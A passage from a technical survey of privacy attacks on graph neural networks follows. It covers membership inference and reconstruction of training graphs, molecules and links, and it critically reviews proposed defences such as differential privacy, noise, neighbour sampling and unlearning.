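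The source of the leak makes little difference to the people in the graph. A transductive service answers from the same graph it trained on, so the attacker learns about their relationships either way. But the source does affect what "membership" means. A clique counts as a member because its edges are in the training graph, and the attack is judged on that fact even if the weights contain no information about the clique.

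The table compares this attack with those on single nodes and on graph embeddings.

| | Single node | Clique or path | Contained subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a member | A node that was in the training graph | A set of training nodes whose edges form the structure | A piece of the graph behind a given embedding, whether or not the model trained on that graph |
| What the attacker must already know | The node's features, often its class, and data for shadow models; the optimal attack also needs the surrounding graph | Which nodes to ask about, their posteriors, and a shadow graph with known edges | The graph's embedding, the candidate's nodes, features and edges, and similar graphs to submit to the model |
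| Where the signal comes from | The model's loss on the node and its neighbours, compared with the loss of models trained without the node | Similar posteriors, caused by messages along edges and by likeness between linked nodes | Closeness between the graph's embedding and the candidate's, which doesn't depend on training |
| What a model that never trained on the data would reveal | Nothing beyond the attacker's prior knowledge | Probably much the same, if it answers from a graph with the same edges | Probably much the same |

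## Tests on models closer to real use

Most experiments on nodes and whole graphs used small classifiers trained on a few hundred or a few thousand records, often with little effort to prevent overfitting. A company would usually tune its model more carefully and train it on more data. It might also release something other than a plain classifier, such as a pre-trained encoder, a faster copy of a GNN or a generator of new graphs. Five studies have attacked models of these kinds, but they still use public research data.

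### Predicting the properties of molecules

Krüger and colleagues, some of whom work at the drug company AstraZeneca, tested whether an attacker could identify the molecules that a property-prediction model had trained on. Each record is a whole molecule. In their version of the membership game, the attacker has a molecule and its true class, receives the model's raw output for it, and can draw other molecules from the same source, but doesn't see the model's weights.

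| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training molecules | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | Whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier | 859 | 76% |
| Ames | Whether it causes mutations | 3,264 | 54% |
| DEL | Whether it is a strong binder in a screen against one protein | 48,837 | 5% |
| hERG | Whether it blocks a potassium channel, a risk to the heart | 137,853 | 4.5% |

Krüger and colleagues used an automatic search to choose each model's settings and trained the models with dropout, weight decay and early stopping, which all limit overfitting, so the models were not set up to be easy to attack. They repeated every experiment 20 times with new splits of the data.

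They ran two attacks, LiRA and RMIA, with the same ten shadow models. RMIA divides the target's probability for a molecule's correct class by the shadow models' average probability for it, then computes the same ratio for many random molecules. The score is the share of random molecules whose ratio is at most half that of the tested molecule. If the target gives a molecule 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.5, its ratio is 1.8, so a random molecule with a ratio of 0.8 counts towards the score but one with a ratio of 1 does not.

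The attack found 1% to 3% of the BBB training molecules (9 to 26 of 859) for most types of model when the threshold was set so high that it flagged no non-members. Guessing would find 2. Against one typical model, LiRA found 23, and LiRA and RMIA together found 53. When Krüger and colleagues allowed an FPR of about 1%, LiRA found 100, while guessing would find 10.

An attacker could still make mistakes at a measured FPR of zero, because the BBB test had only about 430 non-members. A threshold just above the highest-scoring of them would on average wrongly flag one new non-member in 431. A rival who screened 100,000 compounds would therefore flag about 230 non-members along with the 23 real members.

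In the typical BBB model, 21 of the 23 molecules that the attacks found belonged to the rarer class. On DEL and hERG, the TPR for the rarer class was up to 20 times the overall TPR for some types of model. In drug screening, the rarer class often contains the active compounds, which a company has the most reason to keep secret. Molecules unlike the rest of the training set were also easier to find in most comparisons.

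Models trained on more data leaked less. On DEL and hERG, only one of the two attacks beat guessing at an FPR of zero, a different one on each dataset. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, RMIA beat guessing on these datasets too.

### Molecular graphs against fingerprints

Krüger and colleagues also gave the models the same molecules in six forms. Four were fingerprints, fixed-length lists of bits that mark whether particular substructures are present, and an MLP processed these. The fifth was SMILES, which writes a molecule as a string of characters, and a pre-trained transformer followed by a convolutional network processed these strings. The sixth was the molecular graph, which a message-passing GNN processed.

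The GNN leaked least on all four datasets and under both attacks. Its median TPR at an FPR of zero was on average 66% lower than that of the other models. On DEL and hERG, it was the only model for which neither attack could identify more training molecules than guessing. The GNN was also among the most accurate models and beat the fingerprint models on hERG.

This does not necessarily contradict the claim that graph structure raises the risk. Most of the evidence for that claim, including Khosla's experiments, concerns edges between records, while the bonds in a molecule all lie inside one record. Wu and colleagues did compare whole graphs and found a large gap between a GNN and an MLP, but the two models had overfitted to very different degrees.

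The comparison doesn't show that message passing itself protects privacy, because the input and the network change together. The fingerprint models also use molecular structure. Each bit of the common ECFP fingerprint records the surroundings of an atom up to two or three bonds away, so the MLP receives a list of substructures while the GNN learns its own summary. If a bit occurs in only a few training molecules, those molecules largely determine the MLP's weights for that bit, whereas a GNN applies the same weights to every atom. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it. A GNN trained on the same atoms with the bonds deleted would be a useful control.

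Krüger and colleagues think it unlikely that their attacks work less well on GNNs, because both attacks use only the model's outputs. Ten shadow models are few, though. On small citation graphs, LiRA found far more members with 128 shadow models than with 8, so the TPRs are probably underestimates for every type of model.

The assumed access is realistic for a model behind a web service. The assumption about shadow data is stronger, since that data came from the same dataset as the target's. Krüger and colleagues point out that private collections often contain kinds of chemistry that public libraries lack, which might weaken the attacks.

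### GNNs pre-trained on several graphs

Developers have begun to pre-train one GNN on graphs from several domains, without labels, so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. Luo and colleagues developed MGP-MIA, a similarity attack that infers whether a node was in such a model's training data. They expected three difficulties: training on varied data reduces overfitting, an attacker is unlikely to have similar data for every domain, and the model outputs embeddings instead of probabilities.

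The attacker still needs a lot of access. MGP-MIA requires the model's weights, its training algorithm, and a shadow graph from the same domain as the target node.

1. The attacker makes the model partly forget a piece of the shadow graph. Earlier work found that such imperfect unlearning can make a model overfit more strongly to the data that remains.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the altered model on part of the shadow graph, with a penalty for changing the weights that matter most in that domain. The result is the shadow model, whose members the attacker knows.
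3. The attacker trains a small neural network to tell members from non-members by how similar their embeddings are to related and unrelated ones.

The table gives the range of accuracy over five graphs, where guessing gives 50%. The simpler attack trains a classifier directly on the embeddings.

| Model | Training task | Simpler attack | MGP-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDGPT | Predicting edges | 61–69% | 74–82% |
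| BRIDGE | Predicting edges | 55–67% | 70–81% |
| GCOPE | Contrastive learning | 50–70% | 80–87% |
| SAMGPT | Contrastive learning | 49–54% | 91–99.9% |

Luo and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, so it's unclear how many members the attack would find at a low false positive rate. Some results also varied widely between runs. On a graph of Amazon computer products, accuracy against SAMGPT averaged 92% with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs.

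The attacker has to alter the model's weights, so the threat is realistic when the weights are public, as they usually are when developers share a model for others to adapt. It doesn't apply to a model that can only be queried through a service. Against models trained to predict edges, the attacker must also know some of the target node's real neighbours. The scale of the tests is much less realistic, since the five graphs have about 47,000 nodes in total and the models trained on half of them. If leakage falls as the amount of data grows, as it did for molecules, a model pre-trained on millions of nodes should leak less than these did.

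### Simple copies of a GNN

A GNN uses a node's neighbours to classify it, which can be slow in a large system. Some developers therefore use distillation, in which they train a simpler student model to imitate the outputs of a trained teacher model. The student can be an MLP that takes only the node's own features as input. Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, in *Unveiling Graph Copycats*, tested whether an attacker who can query only the student could tell which nodes were in the teacher's training graph.

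In their easier setting, the student trains on the same graph as the teacher. The attacker trains a separate MLP on similar data without a teacher and divides the MLP's posterior for each node by the student's. The result goes to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The attacker labels nodes that the autoencoder rebuilds badly as members. With GCN teachers, the attack's AUC was 0.96 on Cora and 0.97 on Citeseer and PubMed.

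Those results don't show that the leak passes through the teacher, because the student was also trained on the teacher's training nodes. Agbaje and colleagues also stress how much the attack depends on the attacker's own MLP, without which the AUC on Cora fell from 0.96 to 0.13. But an attacker who reversed every prediction would get 0.87, so the attack could still distinguish members from non-members without the MLP.

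The harder setting isolates the teacher's contribution better because the student trains on a separate graph. The attacker compares the student's confidence in the node's true class with the confidence of the attacker's own MLP. A regression model, trained on known non-members, then predicts for each node the score that only a small share of non-members would exceed. This gives each node its own threshold without many shadow models. The table shows the results for GCN teachers at an intended FPR of 1%.

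| Graph | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.70 | 0.889 |
| Citeseer | 0.79 | 0.890 |
| PubMed | 0.58 | 0.889 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.58 | 0.889 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.61 | 0.889 |
| Facebook | 0.53 | 0.889 |
| CS | 0.58 | 0.889 |
| Physics | 0.56 | 0.889 |

Agbaje and colleagues interpret the high precision as evidence that even models with a low AUC expose some members with near certainty, but it is much more likely to reflect a high share of members among the test nodes, in which case it is not evidence of leakage. The precision is almost exactly 8/9 on every graph, and it stays there for the other teachers and at lower FPRs. An attack that flagged nodes at random would have this precision if eight in nine test nodes were members. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, the TPR would have to be eight times the FPR every time, even on Facebook, where the attack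 barely beats guessing overall.

The AUCs are the better evidence, and they range from 0.51 to 0.80 across all four types of teacher. Some information about the teacher's training nodes seems to remain after distillation, but it is weak on most of these graphs.

Agbaje and colleagues also predicted links from the student's posteriors, with an AUC of up to 0.875 on Citeseer. The student never sees an edge, so they conclude that it learned about the links from its teacher. But linked papers tend to contain similar words, so an MLP might give them similar outputs anyway. Running the same attack on an MLP trained without a teacher would show how much of the 0.875 comes from distillation.

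This attack assumes the most realistic access of the attacks on nodes, since companies put small student models behind prediction services. The attacker's data was less realistic. It came from the other half of the same benchmark graph, so it was about as similar to the target's data as shadow data can be.

### Training shared among several owners

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. Each client computes gradients on its own data and uploads them to a server, which averages them and returns the updated model. In *Who Owns This Sample*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is one of the clients and wants to know whether a node was in the training data and which client it belongs to. If the clients are hospitals or banks, revealing which one a node belongs to could be as sensitive as revealing that it was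 in the training data.

The attacker trains a GNN on a similar public graph, then trains a membership classifier on the embeddings from the GNN's first layer. The attack's AUC against federated GCNs ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 across six graphs and five ways of combining the clients' updates. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.65 against GAT and from 0.58 to 0.80 against GraphSAGE.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues report results from the public graph that worked best for each target, and a real attacker couldn't know which one that was. It's also unclear why the classifier transfers, since they describe no step that matches the attacker's embeddings to those of the shared model.

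Finding the owner takes more access, because the attacker must intercept the gradients that other clients upload.

1. The attacker invents a graph with random features and edges and computes the gradients it would produce.
2. The attacker adjusts the invented graph until its gradients point in nearly the same direction as the intercepted ones. Penalties favour graphs with few edges and with similar features on linked nodes.
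3. The attacker runs the result through the first layer of the shared model and averages the embeddings of each class, which gives one typical embedding per class for each client.
4. The attacker assigns the target node to the client whose typical embedding for the node's class is most similar to its own.

The table shows how often this identified the right client when the server used simple averaging.

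| Graph | 3 clients | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 42% | 35% | 22% |
| Physics | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| DBLP | 53% | 37% | 23% |
| Random guess | 33% | 20% | 10% |

A random guess among all clients is too weak a baseline. Li and colleagues divided each graph so that linked nodes stayed together, which spread the classes unevenly among the clients. Step 4 then rules out any client that has no nodes of the target's class. If only five of ten clients had nodes of that class, a random choice among those five would be right 20% of the time, about as often as the attack is. An attacker who knew only how many nodes of each class every client held might do as well without reconstructing anything.

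Every client in a federated system receives the shared model, so the membership attack assumes realistic access. Intercepting the uploads is much harder, since ordinary connection encryption would prevent it. The server is a more plausible attacker, because it receives each client's gradients unless the system hides them.

### Generators of new graphs

A graph diffusion model generates graphs, such as candidate molecules. Training adds noise to real graphs in many small steps and teaches a network to undo each step, so the trained model can turn pure noise into a new graph. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks three such models, EDP-GNN, GDSS and Digress. The attacker tries to determine whether a whole graph was in the training data and sees only what the model generates.

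In the membership attack, the attacker submits a candidate graph and receives 100 generated graphs. The attacker expects a generator trained on the candidate to return graphs that more closely resemble both the candidate and one another. The attacker converts each graph to a vector that summarises the patterns of random walks on it, computes four similarity measures, and trains a classifier on them. The version that compares the generated graphs with one another usually worked better. The table gives that version's AUC and its TPR at a stated FPR of 0.1.

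| Collection | EDP-GNN | GDSS | Digress |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.750 / 0.234 | 0.936 / 0.551 | 0.951 / 0.472 |
| ENZYMES | 0.913 / 0.539 | 0.880 / 0.562 | 0.869 / 0.332 |
| IMDB-B | 0.995 / 0.878 | 0.999 / 0.970 | 0.989 / 0.727 |
| QM9 | 0.854 / 0.456 | 0.849 / 0.472 | 0.829 / 0.407 |

Some of these AUCs and TPRs are inconsistent with each other. The TPR never falls as the FPR rises, so an attack with a TPR of 0.727 at an FPR of 10% has an AUC of at most 0.1 × 0.727 + 0.9, or 0.973, but the reported AUC is 0.989. The TPRs may be for an FPR below 10%, which would make the attack more dangerous than it looks, or one set of figures may be wrong. If the FPR was 10%, even the best of these attacks would mostly flag non-members when members are rare.

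The test also seems to have given the attacker a lot of help. Wang and colleagues describe training the classifier on half of the generator's members and an equal number of non-members, then testing it on the rest. An outsider wouldn't know half of the members. For MUTAG, which has 188 graphs, this split leaves about 47 non-members for testing. Their other setting is a fairer guide to what an outsider could do, because the classifier learned from one collection of graphs and attacked another. In that setting, its AUC against EDP-GNN ranged from 0.66 to 0.90.

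Access to the generator's weights added little. An attack that used the generator's gradients did about as well as the one that used only its output, and an attack that used the generator's loss usually did worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training graphs without any candidate graphs to test. They generated 1,000 graphs, paired each with the most similar other one, kept the closest tenth of the pairs, and treated the edges each pair shared as a training graph. This exactly recovered between 3% and 22% of the training graphs, depending on the generator and the collection. The 36% in their introduction is the highest share recovered approximately rather than exactly. These figures count only matches with training graphs. Many of the graphs are small, and a good generator might produce a common small molecule without having memorised it. Measuring the share of held-out graphs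 that the same method recovers would show how much of the result is memorisation.

The membership attack needs a service that accepts a graph and returns variations on it. A service that only supplies new graphs would prevent the membership attack but not the reconstruction attack.

### Attacks on systems in use

None of the five studies attacked a model that an organisation had put into service, or describes a case in which someone else did. Krüger and colleagues' example of a competitor who queries a company's web service is hypothetical. The work of Shokri and colleagues is still the closest to an attack on a commercial system. They trained models through Google's and Amazon's cloud services and then attacked them, but they supplied the training data themselves, so they knew who the members were.

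The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attack through a prediction service looks like ordinary queries, and a company that learned about a rival's compounds this way would have no reason to announce it. The attacker also can't check the result, since only the owner knows what was in the training data. The owner is therefore in the best position to run a realistic test, and Krüger and colleagues have published software that lets a company attack models trained on its own molecules before it releases one.

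## Experiments on defences

Model owners can try to stop these attacks by adding noise during training, changing the training graph, or altering the model's outputs. Most published defences are supported only by experiments. Differential privacy has a formal guarantee, but on graphs the strength of that guarantee depends on what counts as one record.

### One edge, one node or one graph

Differential privacy keeps the probability of any output within a factor of e^ε when one record is added or removed. In graph data, the record can be an edge, a node or a whole graph. Methods that use Gaussian noise usually satisfy a slightly weaker version, which also allows a small additive difference δ.

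| Unit | G and G′ differ by | What the guarantee limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | One edge | What the trained model reveals about any single link | Whether a node was in the training graph |
| Node | One node with its features, label and edges | Node membership, and single links at up to 2ε | What the model's answers reveal about the graph it runs on |
| Whole graph | One graph in a collection | Graph membership | What a released embedding reveals about its own graph |

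Node-level privacy also protects links, because deleting an edge is the same as removing one of its nodes and then adding the node back without that edge. Each step adds ε to the privacy bound. Fu and colleagues use a narrower node-level definition, in which the two graphs differ only by the edges of one node, so it protects a person's connections but not their features or presence.

An edge-level guarantee weakens when the secret involves several edges. If ε is 1 for one edge, it is 2 for a path through three nodes, which has two edges, and 6 for a clique of four nodes, which has six. At ε = 6, an output can be about 400 times as likely with the clique as without it.

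Edge-level differential privacy also places no limit on how much a network leaks about node membership. A network that ignores edges satisfies it with ε = 0, since its weights would be the same whatever the edges were. Networks of this kind still leaked which graphs they had trained on when Wu and colleagues attacked them.

### Why a node costs more than a picture

The standard private training method computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise has to hide the largest change that one record could make to the sum. In image training, for example, each picture affects only its own gradient, so removing one changes the sum by at most C.

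Removing a node from a graph can change the embeddings of all nodes within as many steps as the GNN has layers. Suppose a node has 10 neighbours, each of those has 10 further neighbours, and the model has two layers. Removing the node can then change the embeddings of 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 other nodes. The node's own gradient disappears, which changes the sum of gradients by up to C, and each of the other 110 gradients can reverse direction, which changes the sum by up to 2C. The sum can therefore change by up to 221C in total, so the noise has to be 221 times as large as for images to give the same ε. A third layer would raise the number of affected nodes to 1,110.

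This is a worst case, which a guarantee has to cover. If the training graph has 630 nodes, the sum of the gradients is at most 630C long, and noise with a standard deviation of 221C in every weight would swamp it. An owner can reduce the noise needed by letting each node pass messages to only a few others. With a limit of 3, at most 12 other nodes change and the total falls to 25C, but the model then leaves out most of the neighbourhood. Real networks also contain nodes with thousands of edges, and Fu and colleagues study only edge-level privacy because protecting nodes is so difficult.

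A graph classifier avoids this problem if its training graphs are separate. Each graph has one loss and one gradient, however many atoms it contains, so removing a graph changes the sum by at most C. The owner still has to avoid batch normalisation, which makes the output for one graph depend on the others in the same batch. Related graphs weaken the protection. If a company's training set contains 20 variants of one compound, a guarantee of ε for each compound becomes 20ε for the whole family. The noise also does more harm when the training set is small, because there are fewer gradients to average it out.

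Khosla showed that the usual audit can report a leak that doesn't exist when the data is a graph, so owners who train with node-level privacy can't easily confirm that the protection works by attacking their own model.

### Noisy answers and smaller neighbourhoods

The early defences for node classifiers have no formal guarantee. Olatunji and colleagues tested two that change the trained model's outputs but not the model itself.

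The first defence adds Laplace noise to the posterior. It shuffles the class probabilities, splits them into two to four groups, and adds the same random number to every probability in a group, because separate noise for each class adds a lot of noise when there are many classes. In the second defence, when someone submits a node with its neighbourhood, the model owner keeps at most three of the node's direct neighbours, chosen at random, and discards the others.

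They measured the loss of utility as the share of nodes whose predicted class changed. The table gives the AUC of their attack on a GCN after each defence.

| Graph | Average neighbours | Plain noise, no labels changed | Grouped noise, no labels changed | Grouped noise, 10% of labels changed | Fewer neighbours, no labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
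| Citeseer | 2.7 | 0.880 | 0.846 | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| Flickr | 10.1 | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.680 | 0.500 |
| Reddit | 70.4 | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.500 |

Discarding neighbours looks like the better defence, especially on dense graphs. Olatunji and colleagues report that it cut the attacker's success by 9% on Citeseer and 15% on Cora, but by 65% on Flickr and 80% on Reddit. It also distorted the posteriors much less than noise did. On Reddit, the distance between the true and altered posteriors was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for grouped noise and 0.82 for plain noise.

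The results on Flickr and Reddit may reflect a failure of the attack more than the strength of the defence. The reported recall and AUC are exactly 0.5 on both graphs. If recall is averaged over members and non-members, an attack that gives every node the same answer would score exactly 0.5. An attack model trained on normal posteriors could easily fail this way when the posteriors change. An attacker who also discarded neighbours from the shadow model's queries might recover much of the signal.

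An attacker can also get around this defence simply by submitting the node without any neighbours, which leaves the owner nothing to discard. He et al. found that such queries made their attack more accurate, so the defence may push an attacker towards the better attack.

If the owner adds fresh noise to the posteriors for every query, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Grouping adds the same noise to every probability in a group, so even a single answer preserves the exact differences between them.

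A defence that never changes the predicted label, however much noise it adds to the probabilities, can't reduce the accuracy of an attack that calls every correctly classified node a member. Judging by the train-test gaps of the GraphSAGE models that He and colleagues attacked, this attack would be right 58% of the time on the Last.fm network and 63% on Citeseer.

### Random edges and bare labels

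He and colleagues tested a defence that adds random edges to the training graph. A node with more neighbours contributes less to its own embedding, so the model should memorise less about it. When they added 20 times as many edges as the graph originally had, the accuracy of their combined attack on GraphSAGE fell from 80.1% to 66.0% on Citeseer. On Last.fm it fell by 10.3 points, from 68.7% to 58.4%, but the model's own accuracy also fell by 8.6 points, from 81.9% to 73.3%.

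The attacker trained the shadow model on a graph without random edges. It would be fairer to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and adds random edges to the shadow graph too.

Their other defence returns only the predicted label. On the larger version of Cora this lowered the attack's accuracy from 76.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. But they used an attack built for posteriors and gave it labels in place of the probabilities. The attack did not use the true class, so it had no way to check whether a prediction was right. The later label-only attack of Conti and colleagues, which does use the true class, did better than that even against models with little overfitting. Returning only labels therefore helps, but much less than the first result suggests, and customers lose the confidence scores.

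### Training graph classifiers on wrong labels

Li and colleagues measured how wrong labels encourage a graph classifier to memorise, and designed a training method to counter this effect. The method starts after a few ordinary rounds of training.

1. It selects the graphs with the lowest loss, which probably have correct labels.
2. For each class, it finds the main direction in which the embeddings of these graphs point. Graphs whose embeddings fit the direction of their labelled class badly count as mislabelled.
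3. It gives the mislabelled graphs new labels, based partly on which class direction they fit best and partly on the model's predictions.
4. It trains on the corrected labels, with an extra objective that pulls the embeddings of graphs in the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

With 30% of the labels wrong, this defence classified 81.6% of test graphs correctly on MUTAG and 72.9% on NCI1, compared with 73.2% and 66.4% for a plain GIN. Li and colleagues also report that it reduced the accuracy of their privacy attacks to below 60%.

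Only part of that result concerns membership, because the NCI1 experiment used the subgraph attack, which doesn't test it. Pulling the graphs of a class together should weaken that attack whether or not the model memorised anything, because a piece of one graph then fits the others better.

The evidence about membership comes from MUTAG, which has 188 compounds. Even a test on all of them would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so an accuracy just under 60% does not rule out a real leak. The result is still plausible, because correcting the labels leaves the model with less to memorise.

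The extra objective could, however, help a different attacker. Pulling embeddings together resembles contrastive learning, which left node models especially open to the similarity attack of Luo and colleagues. An attacker who holds graph embeddings could try that attack on this classifier. The attacks of Li and colleagues wouldn't reveal any such weakness, because they use the loss, the correctness of the prediction or a subgraph.

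### Noise on released embeddings

Privacy guarantees from training don't protect a graph whose embedding the owner releases, since the embedding depends on that graph as well as on the weights. The owner has to add noise to the embedding itself. The team that developed the subgraph attack tested this by adding Laplace noise to every entry, using protein and molecule collections and three pooling methods. Without noise, the attack had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.98 on the two protein collections for subgraphs containing 80% of a graph's nodes. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 made the attack much weaker and reduced graph classification accuracy only slightly. Still more noise damaged both the attack and classification accuracy.

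Classification probably survives the noise because it depends only on which side of a boundary an embedding falls. The attack depends on small differences spread over all 192 entries, which noise hides more easily.

A rough calculation shows how far this is from a guarantee. Laplace noise with scale β gives

ε = largest possible total change in the entries / β

and a standard deviation of 2 means β = 1.41. Suppose the embedding is the average over 100 nodes and every entry of a node's embedding lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one node, if we ignore its effect on its neighbours, changes each of the 192 entries by at most 0.02. The total is 3.84, so ε is 2.7, a modest guarantee for one node. Replacing a piece of 80 nodes can change each entry by 1.6, a total of 307, and ε is then about 217, which is no guarantee at all. The attack may fail in practice, but another attack could succeed, and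 noise strong enough to hide the whole piece would leave little for the owner's partners to use.

Another team defended node embeddings against the clustering attack that Duddu and colleagues introduced. Its method compresses the graph with an autoencoder, adds Gaussian noise to each node's compressed vector, and rebuilds the edges from the noisy vectors. The owner then runs the GNN on the rebuilt graph and releases the resulting embeddings. On Cora and Citeseer, noise with a variance of only 0.05 cut the attack's accuracy to about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. On Pubmed, the attack weakened gradually as the noise increased.

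The team measured the loss of usefulness by how well the rebuilt graph predicted the real edges, so its experiments don't show how much worse the embeddings became for classifying nodes. A rebuilt graph that scores well contains most of the real links, and the embeddings come from that graph. The better the defence scores on this measure, the more it may reveal about who is connected to whom.

### Hiding links, cliques and whole networks

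One defence against the clique and path attack, from the same researchers, adds noise to only part of each node embedding. It estimates how much each entry contributes to classification using Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, and adds Laplace noise to the entries that contribute least. The noise still changes the posteriors, and therefore the similarities between nodes that the attack relies on.

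Adding noise to 20% of the entries reduced the AUC of the three-node attack on a GAT trained on Citeseer by 14.3%, from about 0.84 to about 0.72. Node classification performance barely dropped, even with noise on 80% of the entries. An attacker who sees the embeddings could work out which entries are noisy and compare nodes on the rest, and so do better than one who sees only posteriors.

The designers also tried adding noise to the posteriors and to the gradients during training. Noise on the least useful entries gave the best balance of protection and accuracy on all three graphs, and gradient noise came last or tied for last. They explain that a model trained with noisy gradients still uses the real edges when it computes its embeddings. This explanation is sound, and it applies to any defence that protects only the weights of a model that still answers from the private graph. The comparison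 doesn't show how the methods would perform at a given ε, because the designers matched them by noise scale and not by the strength of any guarantee.

Edge-level differential privacy can cover that graph too. Fu and colleagues, whose influence attack had rebuilt every edge in the pieces of graph they targeted, tested six such methods:

- **EdgeRand** flips entries in the table of edges at random, which deletes some real edges and adds false ones.
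- **LapEdge** adds Laplace noise to the same table.
- **Eclipse** compresses the table into a few components and adds noise to those.
- **PrivGraph** divides the nodes into communities, adds noise to the connections within and between them, and generates a new graph.
- **GAP** adds Gaussian noise to the aggregated messages.
- **LPGNet** replaces the edges with noisy counts of each node's links to clusters of nodes.

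None of the six worked well. Each one either left much of the network's structure exposed or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

The number of false edges EdgeRand adds explains why the range between the two failures is so narrow. The method flips each entry with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Cora has 5,429 edges among about 3.67 million pairs of nodes. At ε = 8, EdgeRand keeps all but two of the real edges and adds about 1,200 false ones, so 82% of the edges in the noisy graph are real. An attacker who recovers that graph has nearly all the real edges. At ε = 5, it adds about 24,500 false edges, and only 18% are real. That hides the network much better, but the GNN averages each paper mostly with unrelated ones. An ε of 5 for one edge means 500 for a piece of the network with 100 edges, so the formal guarantee doesn't extend to the structure as a whole.

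Fu and colleagues propose a defence, Private Graph Reconstruction, that trains the GNN on a synthetic graph with no edges from the real one. Training alternates between updating the GNN on the synthetic graph and adjusting that graph's edges, so that a GNN trained on them performs about as well as one trained on the real edges. Across four data sets and three kinds of GNN, the defence greatly reduced leakage and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. An attacker who knew the design and its settings reduced its effectiveness by at most 0.4%. Another version adds an edge-level privacy guarantee.

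This is the strongest result among the defences for links, partly because the defence was tested against an informed attacker, unlike most of the others. However, the attacker in these experiments already knows every node in the graph and its features, so the defence doesn't address node membership. Changing the edges also can't hide links that the nodes' own features reveal, as they often did in the experiments of He, Jia and colleagues.

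### Deleting data after training

People sometimes ask a model's owner to delete their data after the model has been trained on it. Graph unlearning methods try to remove the influence of a node or an edge from the trained weights without retraining the model. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if the data had never been in its training set.

D'Angelo and colleagues showed that a deleted link, such as a friendship, can still be easy to infer even from a model retrained without it, because unlearning doesn't change the nodes' features or the remaining edges.

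Deleting a node can also leave a trace. In the earlier one-layer example, removing node b moves the model's output for its neighbour a from 0.5 to 1, and anyone who queried a before and after the deletion sees the change. In a two-layer model with 10 neighbours per node, removing one person can shift the answers for 110 others near them in the graph. Someone who kept the old answers could use this pattern to work out who had asked to be removed, which may be more sensitive than the fact that they were a member. Perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this, because the models before and after the deletion ought to differ.

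Imperfect unlearning can strengthen a model's overfitting to the remaining data, an effect that Luo and colleagues used in their attack. An owner who honours one person's deletion request with a crude method might therefore make the other members easier to identify.
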